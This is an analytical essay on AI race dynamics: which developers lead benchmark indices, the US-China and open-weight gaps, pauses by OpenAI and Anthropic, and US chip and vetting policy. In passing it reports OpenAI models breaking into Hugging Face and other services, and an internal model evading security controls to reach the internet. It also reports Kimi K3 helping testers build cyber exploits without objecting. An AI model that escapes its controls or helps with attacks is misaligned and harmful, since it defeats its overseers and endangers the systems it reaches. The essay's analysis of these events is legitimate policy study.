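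The leading company changes less often than the leading model. In Epoch AI's table of scores, eight of the 17 new leaders were OpenAI models that overtook other OpenAI models. The other nine moved the lead between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had the best public model for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three unbroken stretches of roughly six to seven months. Google's two periods in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days.

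Some changes of leader also rest on score differences too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring 0.3 points more, far less than the margin of error. If we ignore that difference, OpenAI led for 15 months, until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

The size of a lead in points is a poor predictor of how long it will last. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 5.8 points more than the best model from any other company, which is five months' progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic overtook it after 47 days. In December 2024, o1 led its nearest rival by 7.5 points, which is more than six months' progress at the same rate, but Google passed it in three and a half months. Converting points to months assumes steady progress, but developers advance in jumps. A leader that planned to use its whole lead to be cautious could therefore lose first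 place long before it expected to.

### The gap between the United States and China

The US lead over China is a separate question from a leading US company's lead over its nearest rival, which is usually another US company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models.

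Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that US developers had built every model that led the ECI since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The table below uses Epoch AI's newer scores to show, for each Chinese model, the first US model that scored at least as high and the time between the two releases.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model at that level | Lag in months |
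|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The lag for R1 is well below Epoch AI's minimum of four months. If R1 had scored about three points less, the first US model at its level would have been o1-mini, and the lag would have been 4.3 months. Small revisions to a score can therefore change the lag substantially.

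The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI probably has a political agenda, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but its estimate is close to the one in the table. CAISI's tests, some of them private, put V4 Pro nearer to GPT-5 than to the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models DeepSeek had compared it to. The estimate is less reliable as a measure of China's position than of V4 Pro's. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher on the ECI and was only five months behind.

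Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a much smaller gap, 2.7% as of March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This figure comes from a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. If the top US model had a rating of 1,500, a rating 2.7% lower would be about 1,460, and by the usual formula users would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing users' preferences. The ECI has the same problem. Kimi K3 scored about 3% below Claude Fable 5 on it but was more than four months behind. Users also favor pleasant answers to everyday questions, which many models can give.

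Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, also measures the gap between US and Chinese models in percentages. Its estimate averaged 10% to 15% over the year to May 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, it was about 3%. Chinese models had probably improved relative to US ones, but benchmark percentages also converge when the tests become easy for all models. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that the gap in March ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method. It also found that the scores developers reported for their own models averaged 5 percentage points higher than independent results, with no significant difference between US and Chinese companies.

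Estimates for Kimi K3 varied the most. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding ranking, and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 trailed only those two US models. Scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Fable 5, the older of the two, came out 37 days before K3. The method used in the table gives a lag of about five weeks on that index, compared with 4.4 months on the ECI. Part of the difference comes from the choice of US models. Without OpenAI's expensive Pro models, K3's lag on the ECI falls to 2.8 months.

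*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at finding ways to attack software. A developer seeking a decisive advantage would care more about such skills than about web design, so an overall score may understate the lead that matters in a race.

Later estimates still differ. In October 2026, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on training with US models' answers.

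### Open-weight models

The gap between open and closed models matters for a different reason, because any developer can start from an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for a four-month gap for Chinese models.

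Epoch AI's two averages are hard to reconcile. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to rise 8 points. It rose faster than that in early 2026, which explains part of the difference. The true gap may also be larger than either figure, since Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to benchmarks.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models partly measures the same thing as the gap between countries. The two differ when a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.7-Max. A short open-weight lag limits how far anyone can fall behind in a race. A company that stopped its own research could return a few months behind the frontier by building on a free model, at least while others kept publishing such models.

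### What public scores hide

Developers have models that the public has not seen. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro seemed to put OpenAI five months ahead. That same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations were already using it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's real lead may therefore have been much smaller than its public one.

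The same problem affects Google's 16 days in the lead in spring 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March, and OpenAI's o3 replaced it on 16 April. But OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, so it probably had the stronger model throughout, even if it improved o3 before the launch.

Companies know their own position better than outsiders do. Anthropic calculates an internal version of the ECI, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Rivals can't see those results, so the industry resembles the version of the Oxford model in which each team knows only its own capability and the weakest teams take the most risk.

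Scores also don't show how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used almost seven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek later used for V4 Pro, which reached nearly the same score, although Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Matching an existing model evidently takes less compute than building the first of its kind. But the company with more compute can train its next model sooner and run more copies of it for research. Two companies with equal scores may therefore have very different chances of leading a year later.

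### Are those behind less careful?

Prediction 3, that those behind take more risk than those ahead, had only weak support in the laboratory. For real developers, we can compare rank with published safety practice. The table gives each developer's best ECI score by mid-August 2026 and converts the gap between that score and Claude Fable 5's into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best ECI | Months behind | Evidence about safety practice |
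|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | Detailed framework; about 6% of research compute for safety in one week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 0.7 | Detailed framework; about 200 safety staff |
| Moonshot AI | 157.3 | 4.4 | K3's safeguards failed to block help with cyberattacks |
| Google | 157.1 | 4.6 | Detailed framework; more commitments strengthened than weakened in a recent revision |
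| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 156.2 | 5.4 | Four framework revisions with no account of the changes; two or three safety staff |
| Meta | 155.2 | 6.3 | New framework in April 2026, more rigorous by Meta's account |

The two leaders publish a great deal about safety, and two of the followers look less careful, which fits the prediction. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped British and US government testers develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting. OpenAI, by contrast, published results showing how well GPT-6 Astra can write exploits without its safeguards, including a perfect score on one benchmark.

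Rank explains little among the followers, however. Google, Moonshot and xAI are within about a point of each other but differ greatly in what they publish, and Meta is last in the table although it recently tightened its rules. Other differences could also explain the leaders' apparent caution. The leaders have more money and get more attention from regulators. Their frameworks require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, so a leader needs more protection than a follower to be equally safe. Moonshot also has less reason to build safeguards because it releases its weights, and users can strip safeguards from a model they have downloaded. And a company that publishes little may still test carefully.

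Comparing a company with itself at different times avoids some of these problems. Anthropic dropped its requirement to pause in February 2026, when OpenAI led the ECI, and delayed training its next model in November, when it was at or near the top of the index. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which had no close rival when it came out, but only days with o3, which it released while Google was ahead. It also brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 during Google's 23 days in the lead. All these cases fit prediction 3.

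Two other cases do not fit the pattern. OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, when it already had the highest-scoring model, and it paused some training in August 2026, when Anthropic was slightly ahead. With so few cases, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The case of o3 is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI had announced o3 months before Google took the lead, so OpenAI's managers had good reason to think they were behind only in publicly released models.

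## What happens when one developer holds back?

Prediction 4 concerns unilateral restraint, meaning a developer's decision to delay, limit or withhold work without a binding promise that rivals will do the same. Under this prediction, rivals will take advantage of the restraint, so even a developer that is ahead cannot safely wait.

Rivals exploit restraint if it causes them to speed up, gain users or capability, or loosen their own safeguards. That causal link is hard to establish. A rival that launches on a date it had already chosen has not sped up, even if the launch hurts a competitor that is waiting. A rival can also gain users without changing anything it does. This puts the developer that held back at a disadvantage, but it isn't the reaction that would make a race escalate.

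How much a developer loses by holding back also depends on what it holds back. A company that keeps a finished model off the market loses customers, but its researchers can still use the model. A company that delays training gives up capability as well, which matters much more in a race for a decisive advantage.

### Four earlier cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. The closest thing to a reaction came in August, when two graduate students, who were not competitors, published their own copy of the full model, partly to show that withholding it achieved little. Nvidia announced a language model about five times as large that month, but the company was already researching large models. Nobody was selling chatbots yet, so there were few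 users to gain.

OpenAI benefited greatly from Google's refusal to release its early chatbots, since ChatGPT had almost no competition for two months. But OpenAI's executives hurried because they expected rivals to stop holding back, not because Google was holding back.

Anthropic held back the release of Claude in 2022, with a similar result. OpenAI launched a comparable chatbot about three months later and won the users. Anthropic had made no public promise to wait, so its restraint could not have reassured OpenAI's executives.

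OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Google sped up during those months, but in response to ChatGPT. No rival gained a lead, since GPT-4 remained the leading model for about a year after its release. Before the launch, OpenAI asked forecasters what might make competitors accelerate. According to the safety report published with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce the acceleration. They expected rivals to react to the launch (prediction 1) but not to exploit a delay.

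### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a vulnerability-finding model, and gave it only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's restraint may partly explain why GPT-5.5 Pro spent 47 days at the top of the ECI. But nothing shows that OpenAI launched the model earlier because of that restraint, and OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI also didn't loosen its safeguards against cyberattacks, and in August it delayed one of its own models because of the model's cyberattack capabilities.

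*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) uses game theory to study how long a developer in Anthropic's position should wait. In the game, the developer decides when to give a new model to a defender, who repairs software, and to an attacker, who breaks into it. Each round represents a week, in which each side attempts one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped.

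The defender gains much more from getting a better model before the attacker does than from both sides getting it. A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put this chance at 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping the patch always succeeds. A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average. If both sides have the model, the attacker is ready after 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks, while the defender ships the patch after 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, its chances of finding the flaw and building the exploit fall to 22% and 14%. It then needs 11.7 weeks, so the defender finishes first on average.

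The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of waiting. Landolt and colleagues set this penalty at 0.05, on a scale where a fully exposed flaw does damage of 1 each time the attacker uses it. With two flaws, the developer does best by giving the defender the model 24 weeks before the attacker. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48, while the penalty for waiting is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

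The case for giving the defender some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what a week's delay costs the company, so Landolt and colleagues picked a value from the range where the decision is not trivial. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is about 12 weeks. The success rates are estimates that five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, made from benchmark results. When the researchers varied those estimates at random 150 times, a head start for the defender was still the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of cases.

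The model also has only one developer, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition to future work. This matters a great deal for prediction 4. If a rival releases an equally capable model to the public after eight weeks, the attacker catches up whatever the first developer does, and the remaining 16 weeks of waiting cost 0.8 and protect nobody. Since GPT-4, the median lead on the ECI has lasted about seven weeks. A developer that expects its lead in cyber capability to be that short has little reason to plan a 24-week wait.

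The game also cannot explain why Anthropic held back, because it assumes that the developer cares about the defender's welfare. It shows what such a developer should do.

### The slower summer

Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed almost to have paused by August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading. Both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would share in the gains.

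The pause was slight, measured by the best public score. Claude Fable 5 held first place from June until at least mid-August, a little over nine weeks, while the median time in first place is seven. Four developers launched lower-scoring models within eight days in July, and the best score rose unusually fast between June and late November.

If the leaders did slow down, the companies behind them gained little from it. In mid-August Google was still more than four months behind on the ECI, and Siegler describes it as having fallen behind again, perhaps because of internal politics or a lack of focus. Moonshot's Kimi K3, begun before the summer, trailed by only slightly less than its predecessor had in April. Both companies could have used the lull to catch up, so their failure to do so is better evidence that the frontier is hard to reach than that they were willing to cooperate.

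### OpenAI's pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then restored access one type of work at a time, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

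*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. Other research and work on customer products continued. The pause was also shorter than the announcements suggested. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying its next flagship model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

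Rivals kept launching models, including SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but no public evidence shows that either company brought its launch forward because OpenAI had paused.

Rival executives' statements in September contradicted prediction 4. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and TheWrap reported that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, backed him. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement between competing developers. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

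OpenAI and Anthropic may have been responding to the same events, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's restraint made Anthropic more cautious. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. Both affected all frontier developers, and he wrote that every one of them should act as if the break-in had happened to it. Any of them could have decided to do so whether or not OpenAI paused. Rivals that speed up together may also be responding to the same news.

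Customers did not clearly punish either company. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups that buy their models were uneasy about the promises to slow down, but this doesn't show that they left. OpenAI's immediate problem was too much demand. Use of Astra was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Some of the people it turned away may have gone to a competitor, but the cause would be scarce computing power, not the pause.

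### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted it. Constantin reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches.

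Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, and the new model will benefit from those improvements.

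The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic applies it to every new model. Lifland estimates that AI able to fully automate AI research would then arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

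Critics thought this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once AI takes over its own improvement. Even if each wait delayed all progress for its full length, the six waits would add only 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

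These estimates give the date when dangerous capabilities arrive but don't measure how well prepared Anthropic will be. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the delay hardly changes that date, because a stolen model would give someone else the same capabilities without Anthropic's safeguards.

For prediction 4, the estimates mean that rivals have little to exploit. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close the leading US companies are. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra was roughly two and a half to four months. A six-week delay to the next model would use up between a third and a little over half of that lead, or only a few days of it if Lifland is right. In either case Anthropic expects to stay ahead, and in the Oxford model a leader in that position has room to be careful.

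A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published its own, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The timing suggests a reply, but *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI may have chosen the date for that reason.

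Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models a day before Anthropic's announcement, so it can't have been responding to Anthropic. Its statement shows what Anthropic is giving up, because Google appears to be using AI in the kind of research that Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts. If Google has no such wait, it could, without changing anything, gain roughly the two to four weeks that Lifland estimates.

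Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after Amodei announced the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The rise suggests that investors did not expect rivals to overtake Anthropic during the delay, since the price should otherwise have fallen. One morning's price change is weak evidence, however, particularly as the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before and Amodei announced several things at once.

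### Why the companies held back

Restraint can be a costly signal, an action that shows a developer is careful because a careless one would not find it worthwhile. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 10 to any developer. If a careful developer loses 8 by delaying, because it uses the time well, and a careless one loses 12, only the careful one will delay. If each loses only 2, both will delay, and outsiders won't be able to tell which one is careful.

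By this standard, the pretraining delay alone is a weak signal. It may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, and Anthropic's shares went up. The slipped launches and the transfer of more than 100 people from other work to safety and security are more convincing, because Anthropic lost revenue and research as a result. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot check most of those decisions. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. That could matter more than the six weeks, because rivals respond to restraint only if they believe it is real.

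Siegler lists some of the commercial motives that cynics suspect, including that the leading developers want to keep competitors from following them or to cut their enormous spending before selling shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone also helps whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei acknowledges part of this benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But a company that wanted only the rule could have campaigned for it without delaying anything.

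The delays might also have happened anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages of training as usual. Anthropic had released new models that autumn, so a gap between runs would not be surprising. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it had passed off a routine gap as a pause. Anthropic could settle the question by letting its evaluators compare the original schedule with what happened.

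OpenAI's framework explains its August pause better than a shortage of computing power does. The framework had committed the company to stop developing a model that reached its highest danger level, and OpenAI had found that Astra might have done so. OpenAI also had to secure its research systems after the break-in, as any company would. That makes the pause less of a sacrifice, but the pause still suggests that a rule written in advance can slow a developer down even in a close contest. The shortage doesn't fit the dates well, because it came from people using Astra, which OpenAI released after the August pause. It might have made a further pause in September cheaper, since the freed chips could serve paying customers.

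The readings are compatible, and Anthropic's behaviour fits a developer that is both worried and competitive. Another LessWrong commenter, Roger Dearnaley, gives the example of a developer that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it gets there first but only a 60% chance if a rival does. It will want everyone to slow down, and will slow down alone only while it expects to stay ahead. Amodei similarly calls stopping infeasible and undesirable but asks for a slower pace. A race model would predict this kind of restraint from a leader, so Anthropic's restraint does not show that it has left the race.

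### The antitrust suit

Developers that hold back at the same time as their competitors face a legal risk that a developer holding back alone does not. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the subscribers' claim that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

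US law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, but a company may slow down alone, even because it has seen a rival do so. Courts therefore look for signs of an agreement, such as conduct that would be against a company's interest unless its competitors did the same. So a delay that is against a developer's interest unless rivals follow is a convincing signal of caution, but it is also useful evidence for someone trying to prove a conspiracy.

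Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

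Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals. That could make restraint less likely in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's theory, where a firm holds back only if it expects the other to do the same.

### Responses that have yet to appear

Rivals gained windfalls from the earlier cases and OpenAI's pauses, but there is little sign that they sped up or loosened their safeguards. Anthropic's delay is too recent to show how rivals will respond. By 5 December, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers had had less than a week to respond in public. A company that decided in December to exploit the delay would have to find spare chips, then train and test a model, so the result might not appear until spring 2027.

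Even then, a fast launch by OpenAI or Google would not show that it was exploiting Anthropic's restraint, because in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium the developer that is behind also hurries until it catches up. Outsiders would need to know whether the rival brought its launch forward after 30 November, whether it cut its tests to do so, and what it did after catching up. It is also too early to know whether Anthropic will start pretraining in January, whether its customers will wait for the models it is withholding, and how the courts will treat the suit.

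## Do the United States and China act like competitors in a race?

A government can slow down every developer in its own country at once, so none of them has to trust the others to slow down too. But it may refuse if it thinks another country would then overtake it. RAND's prisoner's dilemma describes this situation.

If the United States and China are racing, we would expect each to raise its spending when the other does and drop safety rules that might let the other get ahead. We would also expect each to deny the other chips and other inputs, keep its own advances secret, and reject limits on its own development. Rejecting limits is the least reliable sign of a race, because both countries in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from a limit they could enforce. Governments also do most of these things for other reasons. They restrict exports that could help a hostile army, cut regulation to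 please business, and subsidise industries to create jobs.

### Denying chips and selling them

Export controls are the clearest case of one country denying inputs to the other, yet US policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | US decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, October 2023 | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
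| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The 2022 controls cost US chipmakers sales in a large market, so commercial interests do not explain them. They also came almost two months before ChatGPT, when few politicians were talking about AGI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a House committee two reasons for such controls: the United States must keep its technology out of China's military, and it must keep its frontier models ahead. Only the second reason implies a race.

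The November 2026 rule also fits both motives. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that it covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exporters also need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where Chinese customers could otherwise use data centres remotely. Iran and Russia are not close to AGI, so the rule looks as much like ordinary arms control as a move in a race.

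Selling the H200 to China is hard to reconcile with being in a race. In the earlier example from the Oxford model, the chance of disaster was 60%, and it would rise to 70% if chip sales shrank the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.15. The US government asked for 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, which is little compensation for that added risk if it believes it is in such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes from the repeated loosening of export controls that the United States has not consistently behaved as a racer.

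Supporters of selling chips to China reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on US technology. Suppose a ban would give the United States an eight-month lead for three years, then a two-month lead once Chinese chips improved. Continued sales would keep the lead at five months. A government that expects AGI within three years should ban the chips, and one that expects it later should sell them. Selling chips is therefore evidence against a race to AGI in the near future, but not against a longer technological rivalry.

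Even this defence does not explain the reversals. The Trump administration restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and its forecast of AGI is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

### DeepSeek and the case against regulation

Several US policies that look like responses to DeepSeek's R1 were announced or promised before its release. On 14 January 2025, six days before R1 came out, the Biden administration announced an order to speed up the construction of data centres and power plants for AI. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) said it was needed to keep "America's competitive advantage" and protect national security. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI safety order on 20 January, the day of R1's release, but his party had promised to do so in its 2024 platform.

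A week after DeepSeek released R1, Trump called the company a "wake-up call" for US industry. The policy most likely to have been a response is the April restriction on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Chinese developers were buying in large numbers. The restriction lasted three months, and it may have been part of the trade dispute instead, since Trump was also sharply raising tariffs on Chinese goods that April.

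The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined deregulation with measures against China. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan treated export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening as essential. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes a programme, which Trump ordered that month, to sell complete packages of US chips, models and software to allies and partners. Either a race for influence or a wish to help US exporters could explain this programme.

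The Trump administration used the race as an argument against rules. Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. At a summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

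It is less clear that China caused the deregulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies it by citing the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" those laws created. Companies in many industries make the same complaint about state laws. Trump also cut environmental rules for oil and gas, which is not usually seen as a race that one country can win. He would probably have opposed AI regulation even without a Chinese rival, though the rivalry made it easier to win support for his position.

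### The turn towards vetting

US policy moved towards more oversight in 2026, after Anthropic announced its vulnerability-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called Mythos a "wakeup call" in a response published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

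Trump signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to advanced models before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR is a lobbying firm, so it should know what industry wanted.

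The order fits prediction 6, that higher perceived risk means less risk-taking. The administration became more cautious when a model showed a new danger, although Chinese models were only months behind. The cut from 90 days to 30 could reflect fear of China or pressure from companies. Fear of China is the weaker explanation because early access delays a model's release more than its development, and a developer can keep using the model for research while officials test it.

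It is hard to judge how much caution the policy has produced, because a government can make its review process sound strict even if the tests are easy to pass. In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

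### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company signed it. Trump published the signed text on Truth Social.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control agreed to by companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is monitoring models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

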